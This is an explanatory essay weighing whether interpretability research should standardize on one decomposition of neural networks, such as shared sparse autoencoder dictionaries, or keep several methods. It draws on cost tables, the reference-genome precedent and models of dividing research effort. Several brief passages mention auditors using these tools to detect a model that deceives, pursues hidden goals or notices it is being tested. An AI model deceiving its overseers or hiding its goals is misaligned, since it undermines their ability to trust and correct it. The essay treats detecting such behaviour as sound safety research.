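# Whether interpretability research should standardize on one decomposition or keep several

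## What a decomposition is and what could be standardized

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network by describing the computations inside it, rather than only its inputs and outputs. Most of this work starts by breaking the network into simpler parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle of splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. Researchers split networks in several ways and disagree about whether the field should settle on one.

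The disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose two groups study how the same language model comes to refuse a harmful request. One group reports a hundred of the network's own units, and the other reports a dozen directions from a dictionary it trained for the purpose. Often nobody can tell whether they described one mechanism twice, they found two mechanisms, or one group is wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a real case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare. The problem is fairly general, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers can trace the same behavior through whole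 modules, trained features or single neurons, and each choice needs its own checks.

### Terms and a small example

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each point in each layer. A decomposition is a rule for writing activations, or the computations that produce them, as a combination of simpler parts. Each part is called a feature. A feature is usually a direction in the space of activations, and researchers take it to stand for one property of the input, such as being written in French.

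That definition is less precise than it seems. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. Some researchers call the part that a training run produced a "latent", to avoid assuming that the network itself uses it.

The most obvious parts of a network are its hidden units, or neurons. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that runs across many neurons. If that is right, there are more directions than neurons, and researchers have to find them. The full list of directions that a trained decomposition uses is called its dictionary.

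Suppose a network has only two neurons, and some input produces the activation (3, 4). In the neuron basis, where each part is a neuron, two parts are active, at strengths 3 and 4. In a dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), a single part is active, at strength 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both descriptions reconstruct the activation exactly, so reconstruction alone gives no reason to choose between them.

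The activation (3, 4) can be described as two neurons with values 3 and 4, or as one direction, (0.6, 0.8), with value 5. A preference for fewer active parts would favor the direction, but that preference is the researcher's choice, and which description uses fewer parts overall depends on the other activations in the data. If the network mostly produced (3, 0) on some inputs and (0, 4) on others, the two neurons would describe each case with one part and the direction would rarely help. Counting parts also doesn't show whether later layers use the 5 as a single quantity or use the 3 and the 4 separately. Testing that requires changing the activation and observing the effect on later layers.

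Even experiments of that kind may not identify a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that many incompatible explanations of one behavior can pass strict causal tests. The explanations all predict the behavior and match the network's internal states, but they differ in the algorithm or its location in the network.

### The sparse autoencoder

The best-known way to build a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. Its job is to rebuild each activation from a few active features. Write x for an activation with d entries, and let the dictionary have m features, with m much larger than d. The SAE then consists of an encoder and a decoder, and training minimizes a loss:

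Encoder: f = ReLU(Ex + a)

Decoder: x̂ = Df + b

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The encoder turns the activation into m strengths, one per feature. It compares the activation with each row of the matrix E, and the offset vector a shifts the point at which each feature switches on. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. The decoder uses these strengths to compute x̂, which approximates the activation. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the columns together are the dictionary. x̂ is the sum of these directions weighted by their strengths, plus a fixed offset b.

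The loss has two terms. The first, the squared distance between x and x̂, measures how badly the SAE rebuilt the activation. The second, the sum of the strengths, is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the slope of a count is zero almost everywhere, so it provides no training signal.

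The penalty can shrink without anything becoming sparser. In the small example, doubling the direction (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 1.6) cuts the strength needed to rebuild (3, 4) from 5 to 2.5, which halves the penalty. Standard recipes prevent this by holding every column of D at length 1.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, distinguishes the training objective, which rewards reconstruction and sparsity, from recovery of the underlying structure. No term in the loss measures whether the autoencoder has recovered what the network computes. Researchers can check recovery directly only on synthetic data, where they built the structure themselves.

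Training yields numbered directions without names. Labels are added afterwards, usually by a language model that reads the passages on which each feature is most active. Each run also starts from random numbers fixed by a seed, and two runs that differ only in seed can produce different dictionaries. This is one reason Barez and colleagues advise presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and not as the true features.

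### Other ways to divide the same network

The neuron basis needs no extra training, and it has no reconstruction error because its parts already belong to the network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that it can explain behaviors with as few parts as SAE features do, although many researchers had considered it too tangled to interpret.

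A transcoder keeps the SAE's encoder, decoder and penalty but has a different target. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders to predict an MLP's output from its input. (An MLP is the part of a layer that transforms the activation at each word separately.) A transcoder describes what the MLP does to the network's state, whereas an SAE describes the state at one point. One benefit of transcoders is that the direct influence of one feature on a later one is the product of the earlier feature's activation on the current input and a number that depends only on the weights, and so is the same for every input.

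Crosscoders read activations from several layers, or even from two different models, and rebuild them all from one shared set of feature strengths. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) treats SAEs and transcoders as special cases of crosscoders. It sketches a hypothetical network in which separate SAEs for each layer would list 13 features and an ideal crosscoder only three, because a feature that persists through the network appears again in each layer's SAE. The number of features in a computation therefore depends on the method used to find them.

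All of these methods except the neuron basis fit new parts to the activations. Another option is to split the weights, the fixed numbers the model uses to compute them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) expresses each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices that each read one direction and write one direction. Training looks for a set of these matrices such that any given input needs only a few, and removing the others does little harm even when an adversary chooses which ones to remove. The paper applies the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

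Finally, some researchers translate activations into text instead of decomposing them into parts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations in plain language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) paired two models at Anthropic. One writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

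These translators are not decompositions, since they have no dictionary and no sum of parts, but they can be used for some of the same tasks. A team that wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested could use either. Translators also have an advantage for standardization because their vocabulary is ordinary English, which everyone already shares. However, their descriptions can be inaccurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some that were right about the theme and wrong about the details, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that a description is true, because the score compares vectors, not claims.

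### Four things a field could standardize

People who call for a standard in interpretability can mean at least four different things by it, and someone could support one of them and oppose the rest.

The most concrete thing to standardize is a single released dictionary. One group trains it for a particular model and publishes it, and everyone else loads the same file. Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, is one example. "Feature 4,512" then means the same direction in every paper that uses the file, and results no longer differ because of the training seed. The drawback is that the file covers only the models and layers its makers chose, and everyone who uses it will miss the same concepts.

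A single training recipe is more portable. It would fix the decomposition type, dictionary size, sparsity method and training text, and each group would train its own dictionary on whatever model it studies. Dictionaries trained from different seeds would still differ. Groups would also have to agree on choices that affect which features are found. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them.

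The sparsity setting can matter just as much. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 128 known features, in which an SAE recovered 98.4 percent of the known features when limited to 20 active features per input, but 23.4 percent when the limit was 50. Real language models may behave differently.

The field could instead agree on a vocabulary of feature names, so that "refusal" means the same thing in different dictionaries or models. Someone would have to decide what evidence a direction needs before it gets a particular name, and how specific the names should be. Barez and colleagues give the example of a small dictionary with one feature for the word "bank", which a larger dictionary splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". A shared vocabulary could reasonably include the broad name, the two narrow ones, or all three.

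The dictionary, the recipe and the vocabulary are all common parts, which standardize the decomposition itself. Common tests standardize how researchers evaluate a decomposition and what they report, but leave the choice of decomposition open. Barez and colleagues propose scoring every method on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Completeness is the share of a behavior that the identified parts account for, and a group can measure it whether its parts are neurons, SAE features or pieces of the weights. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that stay open to revision, and they warn against treating them as a checklist that certifies a study as correct. One guideline they give as an example is to also run a method on a random model and check that the apparent findings get worse.

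Groups that use the same parts may still test them differently. Two groups could load the same dictionary and reach different conclusions about a feature because one removed it by setting its strength to zero and the other by setting it to its average. Groups that share only their tests can at least determine whose explanation accounts for more of the behavior.

These distinctions separate three positions. Supporters of one shared decomposition want different groups to work with the same features so that they can build directly on each other's results. Supporters of several decompositions want to keep different methods in use and judge each by how well it helps people understand, predict and change a model for the purpose at hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defends this view against what it calls the "One True Decomposition". Supporters of common tests want groups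 to agree on how to check and report results, but would let each group choose its own decomposition. Lan and colleagues are among the closest to this view.

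## The case for one shared decomposition

The case for a shared dictionary comes mostly from people who train dictionaries and give them away. They argue that sharing is useful, not that their features are the network's true parts, and hardly anyone argues that all researchers should use only one dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes large SAE releases as shared research infrastructure. On this view, the field needs a good enough dictionary that everyone has, much as astronomers need a common star catalogue.

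### What researchers already share

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) was the first large-scale release. It includes SAEs trained on every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models and on selected layers of a third. The main release has over 400 SAEs and more than 30 million features, though many of the features probably overlap. Counting versions with different sparsity settings, there are over 2,000 SAEs.

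Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* followed in December 2025, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total.

Both releases contain several decompositions. The second, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), includes SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders and transcoders that span all the layers of a model, most of them in several sizes and sparsity levels. Anyone who wants a common standard still has to choose one, and recommended defaults have started to narrow the choice. On a download page for *Gemma Scope 2*, Google recommends dictionaries with about 64,000 or 256,000 features and medium sparsity for most purposes.

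Two other projects make these files easy to use. SAELens is an open-source library that loads a published dictionary from its release name and ID in a few lines of code. One of its sets of Gemma Scope dictionaries has "canonical" in its name. Neuronpedia is a website that gives each feature a page with its own link, showing a label and the passages that activate the feature most. For many models, visitors can also turn a feature up or down and see how the model's output changes. By late 2026 the site listed 40 models or model versions and offered a search over 50 million features.

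### Paying for training and labels once

The most obvious argument for sharing a decomposition is that it saves computation. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20 percent as much computation to train their SAEs as was used to train GPT-3, and they say the cost of a full set of SAEs has limited research outside industry. If ten groups had each done the same, they would have used more than twice GPT-3's training computation.

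A single dictionary takes much less compute to train. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), training 30 small SAEs for a Gemma 2 model took 17 hours on two GPUs, or about one GPU-hour each. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports 12 hours on one faster GPU for a dictionary trained on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At the higher end, *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 GPU-hours for a wide SAE on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba.

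That last dictionary has 131,072 features, and labelling them can cost much more than training did. The price per feature depends on how carefully it is labelled. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) prices a single call to a small language model at about $0.0002. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) estimates $0.0235 for having one model write a label from 40 passages and another test it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent proposes a label, tests it and revises it four times, which costs up to $0.13 with the best models.

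The table applies these prices to the 131,072-feature dictionary. It assumes that a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent.

| Expense | One group, or ten that share | Ten separate groups | Saved by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $232 | $2,320 | $2,088 |
| Labels from a single cheap call | $27 | $268 | $241 |
| Labels written and then tested | $3,080 | $30,802 | $27,722 |
| Labels from an agent using a top model | $17,000 | $170,000 | $153,000 |

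With tested labels, ten separate groups would spend about $33,000 in total on training and labels, while ten groups that share would spend about $3,300. The saving is 90 percent in every row because ten groups are splitting one bill, so the dollar amounts are more informative. Cost is hardly a reason to share one dictionary with cheap labels, because the saving is so small. Sharing a full suite with careful labels saves a great deal. At $0.0235 each, labels for Gemma Scope's 30 million features would cost about $705,000, and ten groups that each bought their own would pay about $7 million.

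Labels of a given quality have quickly become cheaper. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that it could label 1.5 million features for $1,300 to $8,500, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. But researchers may spend the savings on better labels. The agent's labels cost 34 times as much as those from a single call to the same model.

A more serious challenge to the cost argument is that most projects don't need a full set of labels. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* first finds the features that affect the model's answers, then labels only those. Across 2,000 prompts, this left about 4,000 of the 425,984 features in one public dictionary and cut the cost of labeling from $10,011 to $94. Ten groups could each do this for a total of $940, less than a tenth of the cost of one complete set. But the method requires a researcher to know which behavior to study.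 An auditor who wants to search a whole dictionary for features related to deception needs labels for all of it.

### Labels that many people can correct

Shared labels can also get better over time. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, describes an early version of the site, a game in which visitors wrote explanations for GPT-2's neurons. They submitted over 10,000, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. More recently, Neuronpedia's *fall update* announced new labels for many Gemma Scope features, written with an improved method. Everyone who used the site got the new labels at once. Ten groups with private labels would each have had to redo the work, and their labels would still have differed, because labels for the same feature can vary between labelling runs.

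Mistakes spread just as easily. A common way to score a feature's label is to show a language model passages with certain words marked and ask whether the marked words fit the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 such tests on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2. The software had cropped each passage around the token where the feature was most active, so that token was usually in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked got 97.9 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on passages that activate the feature and on passages that don't), while the language models got 83.8 percent.

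This means a high score is weak evidence for a label unless it also beats the scores of rules of this kind. The flaw doesn't show that the labels are bad or that the language models used the shortcut, which they rarely did in the few cases that could reveal it. Everyone who relied on the site's scores had the same problem, but Chen could find it because Neuronpedia publishes its test records. The records left out which words had been marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code.

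### Claims that anyone can check

A shared dictionary makes a claim about a feature specific enough to test. Alibaba's Qwen team gives an example in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for seven of its models. One model had answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found that feature 6159 was highly active during the answer, and when they suppressed it, the Chinese disappeared. Anyone can load the same file, suppress the same feature and see whether this prevents the problem on other prompts. If the team had used a private dictionary, a skeptic would have had to train a new one and hope to find a similar feature.

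The number alone isn't enough, because each layer of each model has its own dictionary and its own feature 6159. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* documentation deals with this by giving each SAE an identifier made up of the model, the layer, a short description and the author. (Neurons need no such system, since everyone who downloads a model gets the same neurons in the same order.)

Outsiders can also check the dictionaries, but only if they are published. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how well 44 published dictionaries from several organizations reconstruct activations on the same text.

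Public files also let small groups do work they couldn't otherwise afford. The experiments in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* used public transcoders and a single GPU, and the researchers trained no dictionary of their own. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on how good those transcoders are. Google DeepMind hopes that safety researchers will use Gemma Scope 2 to audit AI agents, but McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open problem whether SAEs can reveal that a model is planning to deceive people or pursuing hidden goals.

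If ten groups suppress feature 6159 and the Chinese disappears each time, they have good evidence that this direction affects the model's language. But because all ten used the same dictionary, they haven't learned whether it left out something else that matters.

### The human reference genome as a precedent

Biologists have already tried something like this. The Human Genome Project published a draft human genome in 2001 and a nearly complete one in 2003, and geneticists have used successive versions of it as a common reference ever since. The reference gave every position a coordinate, so two laboratories could tell whether they had found the same mutation. It also made sequencing cheaper, because most sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, and matching each fragment to a reference is far easier than assembling a genome without one.

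The reference also introduced a bias. About 70 percent of it came from one donor, and software may misplace or discard fragments that differ a lot from it, so studies tend to miss variants that the reference lacks. In 2023 the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium published a draft pangenome, which combines the genomes of 47 people of diverse ancestry. It added 119 million letters of DNA that the standard reference lacked, and using it cut errors in detecting small variants by 34 percent. The pangenome also includes the standard reference, so researchers could keep using the old addresses.

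This history gives supporters of a shared dictionary a useful precedent. Geneticists worked productively for two decades with a reference they knew was flawed, and when they were able to improve it, they added to it instead of starting again. A shared dictionary would probably have a similar bias, toward the concepts it has features for. Later releases might reduce that bias in a similar way, by adding features while keeping the old feature numbers.

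The comparison with the reference genome is limited because nobody knows the alphabet of a neural network, or whether it has one. DNA has four known letters, two laboratories that sequence the same sample get almost the same string, and a better machine can correct a wrong letter in the reference. But two dictionaries for the same layer of a network can disagree without either containing an identifiable mistake. A shared dictionary could still give researchers common addresses, as the reference genome did, but widespread use of those addresses wouldn't be evidence that they correspond to anything in the network.

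A shared reference is also easier to reuse for the human genome than for language models. Two people's DNA differs at roughly one letter in a thousand, so a reference made mostly from one person is useful for studying everyone, and it stays useful for decades. Language models are not this similar to one another, and developers replace them every few months.

### When the model is new or closed

The main practical objection to a shared dictionary is that models are soon replaced. Neuronpedia already lists separate dictionaries for Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The labels and feature numbers built up for Gemma 2 don't apply to Gemma 4, so researchers have to redo this supposedly one-time work for each generation.

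Dictionaries still work after smaller changes to a model. Developers usually turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model by training it further. Lieberum and colleagues took SAEs trained on a base model and used them to reconstruct the activations of its chat version. This harmed the chat model's predictions almost as little as using SAEs trained on the chat model itself. The reconstruction error looked somewhat worse, and they suggest the chat model may have learned some new features that have little effect on predicting the next word.

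Those new features could be the important ones for safety research. The earlier finding about missing refusal features suggests that a dictionary can do well on average and still lack the features an auditor is looking for. McDougall and colleagues therefore started from the base model's SAEs and trained them further on the chat model's conversations. This takes less work than starting over, and researchers can compare the two dictionaries directly. The method wouldn't help with a model trained from scratch.

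Closed models are a harder problem, and the strongest models are closed. An outside group can't record their activations, so it can't train a dictionary for them. It couldn't use a dictionary the developer published either, because finding which features are active requires the activations. A developer could run a service that reports which features are active on a given prompt, but auditors would then have to trust the developer's dictionary and answers.

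One reply to both problems is to standardize the training recipe instead of the dictionary. Anyone could apply the recipe to a new model, and a developer could apply it to a closed one. Work by He and colleagues shows how this goes in practice. They set out to follow Gemma Scope's methods on the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They kept its type of SAE, but their learning rate was nearly three times as high and their batches were five times as large. They trained on public educational web pages, and couldn't have used Google's text because it isn't public. At about the same time, the Qwen team trained SAEs on the base versions of two of the same models, with a different sparsity rule and its own in-house text.

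Even a published recipe may leave something out. The Qwen team discarded extremely large activations before training, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the team didn't specify the exact threshold. Recipes also go out of date. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training, in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also reconstruct the activations. It did so partly to fix flaws found in the first Gemma Scope. If the field had standardized on that 2024 recipe, it would have kept those flaws.

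Sharing only a training recipe loses most of the advantages of sharing a dictionary. Each group still has to train and label its own dictionary. A feature number such as 6159 refers to something different in each one, so a reader can't check a claim about that feature without the original file. Small groups save the effort of finding good settings but still need the computing power for training. A shared recipe does keep groups' results from differing because of arbitrary choices about size, sparsity or text, which is useful but much less than supporters of a shared dictionary want.

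The recipe would recover some of the lost benefits if separate training runs reliably found the same features. Groups could then match their dictionaries feature by feature and copy labels from one to another, and a skeptic could test a claim by training a new dictionary. Some researchers want to make this consistency an explicit goal of SAE design.

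## The case for keeping several decompositions

A method that finds the same features on every training run can still be unsuited to the task, or miss the same things every time. Some people who want to keep several decompositions think no single one could serve every purpose. Others would eventually accept a standard but think it is too early to choose one, and their arguments stop applying once the field knows which method works best.

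### Different purposes need different parts

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* objects to talk of "true" features, or of carving a network at its joints, because such talk assumes that each network has one natural division, whatever the researcher wants to know. This assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. When a larger dictionary splits the "bank" feature in two, they often treat the split as a defect in the method, but it is a defect only if there is one correct level of detail.

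The paper's main comparison is with biology. Some biologists study ecosystems, and others study organs, cells or molecules. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation, while a lower-level explanation describes how ion channels open and close to produce the firing. Neither description is more real than the other, and which one a researcher needs depends on the question. Similarly, the best parts for controlling a model's outputs may differ from those for understanding how it generalizes or for detecting deception.

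Existing methods suit different purposes. Transcoders are suited to studying what a layer computes, and crosscoders to studying how two models differ. Suppressing a single direction was enough to stop a Qwen model from slipping into Chinese, but an auditor looking for hidden goals needs as complete a list of the model's features as possible. Standardizing on one of these tools would make some of the other jobs harder.

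The biological comparison supports less than it seems to, though. Cells make up organs and organs make up bodies, so biologists can move between levels. Those who work at the same level also mostly agree on the parts, as cardiologists do about the heart's chambers. Two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model are often more like two different lists of those chambers than like a list of organs and a list of cells. Someone could accept everything the paper says about levels and still want one standard dictionary for each level or purpose.

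It is also hard to judge a decomposition by its usefulness without asking whether it is true. A deception detector is useful only if it keeps working in cases nobody has checked. Evidence that the model uses the parts the detector reads is the best reason to expect that it will.

### Each method has blind spots

Groups with the same purpose may need several methods too. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type of SAE can pick out only concepts arranged in certain ways. Two types trained on the same activations can therefore find different concepts.

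The limits come from the encoder. In a standard SAE, a feature switches on when a weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a threshold. If the network has two neurons, the feature is on for everything on one side of a straight line and off on the other side. Suppose three concepts lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8) at strengths 1, 5 and 10. A line can separate the weakest or the strongest from the other two, but it can't separate the middle one. So no single feature can respond only to the middle concept, however long the training lasts.

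JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, have the same limit. They differ from standard SAEs by keeping a feature off until it reaches a minimum strength. TopK SAEs keep only the k strongest features for each input. Because these features compete, the regions where they are active can have more flexible shapes. But k is the same for every input, so a simple concept gets as many features as a complicated one.

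Some real concepts seem to break these rules. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models represented the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts, such as truth, seemed to need only one.

They first tested their argument on artificial data, with clusters of points standing in for concepts. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is on for every point in a cluster and for no other points. The best features of the standard and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 when a line could separate a cluster from the rest, but never above 0.5 when no line could. In another test, on five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, the TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

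Hindupur and colleagues also built their own SAE, SpaDE. Its features respond to how close an activation is to a learned point, and it can use more features for some inputs than for others. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. It also had the most specific features on a small language model trained on an artificial grammar and on an image model, where some features perfectly matched classes such as French horns and gas pumps.

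These results could support keeping several methods or standardizing on SpaDE, which did best in the tests. Hindupur and colleagues don't recommend that everyone switch to SpaDE. It assumes that different concepts lie some distance apart, it can split concepts too finely, and it ignores other properties that real concepts may have. The concepts in the tests were also mutually exclusive, whereas a sentence can be in French, about banking and sarcastic. The main experiments didn't include a large language model.

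Researchers mostly don't know how a model arranges its concepts, and comparing methods with different blind spots is one way to find out. If they did know, they could choose an SAE to match, and standardizing on it for that model might work well.

### One behavior, thousands of explanations

Even a method without blind spots might not lead to a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, so it output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1.

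A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is on, but not both. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and answer 1 if either holds. Both algorithms give the same outputs, but an interpretability researcher wants to know which one the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

In one of two searches, the researchers started from the network, tried every possible subnetwork, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, they found 536 ways to read each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' actual values.

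They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry out the steps of each. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' values with values from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in all. In total, one tiny network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

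The median number of explanations from the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In that search, no network had exactly one explanation. Preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow the choice to one either.

These are toy networks, and real models may have fewer explanations. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates, and language models learn a huge number of tasks at once. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s still had many explanations. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that could each perform those layers' part of the task.

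A supporter of a shared decomposition could reply that if thousands of explanations are equally good, the field loses nothing by agreeing on one, just as a country loses nothing by having everyone drive on the right. That is a fair reply if researchers only want to predict and control the behavior they have tested, which the paper treats as a reasonable position. The reply is weaker if they want to know what a network will do in a new situation, because explanations that gave the same predictions in every test so far may give different ones there. Researchers who all used one decomposition would also be more likely to find one explanation and assume it was the only one.

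### How ten groups should divide their work

Even when everyone knows which method is most promising, it can be a mistake for everyone to use it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They all choose X-ray crystallography because it gives each of them better odds than guessing and building models. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

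Kitcher also gives real cases. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway and turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley defended the phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had abandoned it. The theory was wrong, but Kitcher thinks it was good for chemistry that somebody gave it every chance.

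To see when dividing the work helps, suppose ten groups are looking for a decomposition that reliably reveals deception. If n groups work on a method, it succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − e^(−n/3)) for method A and 0.5(1 − e^(−n/3)) for method B. The number in front is the method's ceiling, its chance of success with unlimited effort. The part in brackets rises quickly at first and then levels off, from 0.28 with one group to 0.63 with three and 0.96 with ten. Assume for now that the two methods succeed or fail independently.

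All ten groups on A: 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.77

Seven groups on A: 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72

Three groups on B: 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.32

Chance that at least one method succeeds: 1 − (1 − 0.72)(1 − 0.32) = 0.81

The field does better with seven groups on A and three on B than with all ten on A, and no other split is better. Moving three groups to B lowers A's chance of success by only five percentage points, because many groups were already working on A. Those three groups have a 32 percent chance of success on B, which helps in the 28 percent of cases where A fails.

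But this leaves out what supporters of a standard care about most, which is that a method may improve because everyone uses it. Standardizing would win if having all ten groups on A raised its ceiling from 0.8 to above 0.84, an improvement of only about 5 percent. The dispute over standardization is therefore partly about the size of this gain. Shared tools and labels could plausibly improve a method by 5 percent, although saving money on labels doesn't necessarily raise the chance of success.

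The result also depends on B working in cases where A doesn't. (Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, to keep the algebra simple, and says the conclusions would be similar without this assumption.) For the split to beat full concentration, B needs at least an 18 percent chance of success when A fails. Two types of SAE trained on the same text may well share too many failures for this. An SAE and a decomposition of the weights probably share fewer. For this purpose, having very different methods matters more than having many.

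The example also assumes that the first few groups working on a method achieve the most, but Kitcher considers methods that need a critical mass of workers too. In his formula, such a method succeeds with probability p(3s² − 2s³), where p is its highest possible chance of success and s is the number of groups working on it divided by the number it needs. Once it has enough groups, its chance stays at p. The table shows how this changes the example.

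| How effort pays off | All ten on A | Seven on A, three on B |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly at first, then slowly | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Each method needs five groups | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Each method needs ten groups | 0.80 | 0.67 |

If a method needs the whole field working on it, dividing researchers among several methods is a bad mistake. Interpretability probably has some methods that need this and some that don't, and a single method may have stages of both kinds. A single group can train a small SAE with little compute, so it can learn a good deal about a new type of SAE by itself. A complete set of carefully labelled dictionaries for a large model is closer to the bottom row.

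### Who would choose the worse method?

Each group in the example has better odds on A, but Kitcher argues that ambition can still lead some of them to work on B. Suppose success brings a prize, and every group working on the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Joining a crowded method is then less attractive. With all ten groups on A, each has about an 8 percent chance of the prize, while a lone group on B would have a 14 percent chance. Groups would keep moving to B until it had three, after which none would gain by switching. In this example, that split is also the best one for the field, even though each group acts selfishly.

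Research groups that each choose the method with the best odds for themselves don't always divide in the way that is best for the field. Suppose ten groups are working on method A, and each method needs five groups to have a good chance of success. A group that moved to method B alone would have a 5 percent chance of success, compared with 8 percent if it stayed on A. All ten would therefore stay, even though the field would succeed 90 percent of the time with five groups on each method. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director could solve this by moving many people at once. In interpretability, a large company team could do the same.

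Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that scientists reward whoever makes a discovery first, and give little to those who come second, because this custom spreads effort across research programs in the way that most benefits society. The custom works especially well when a second success adds little to the first. In interpretability, however, a second method that reaches the same conclusion may be valuable as confirmation. If so, giving the credit to whoever is first will lead to too little checking.

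### Settling too early

Groups that see each other's results can also all drop a good method too soon. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four medical researchers who can work on a well-understood old treatment or a new one. Their confidence that the new treatment is better is 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. The two who favor it run tests. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both tests count slightly against it.

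If all four researchers hear both results, their confidence falls to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. None of them favors the new treatment any more, so they stop testing it. Their work on the old treatment gives them no information about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. But if the most confident researcher had known only one of the results, that person would still have been about 56 percent confident, and the tests would have continued.

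Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes. Groups in which each researcher heard only from two neighbors found the better option more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but they took longer. Unlucky results spread more slowly, so somebody was usually still testing the better option when more accurate results came in.

Something like this may have happened to the neuron basis, which many researchers had given up on before Arora and colleagues showed how well it can work. The example is imperfect because researchers also had a theoretical reason, superposition, to look for other decompositions.

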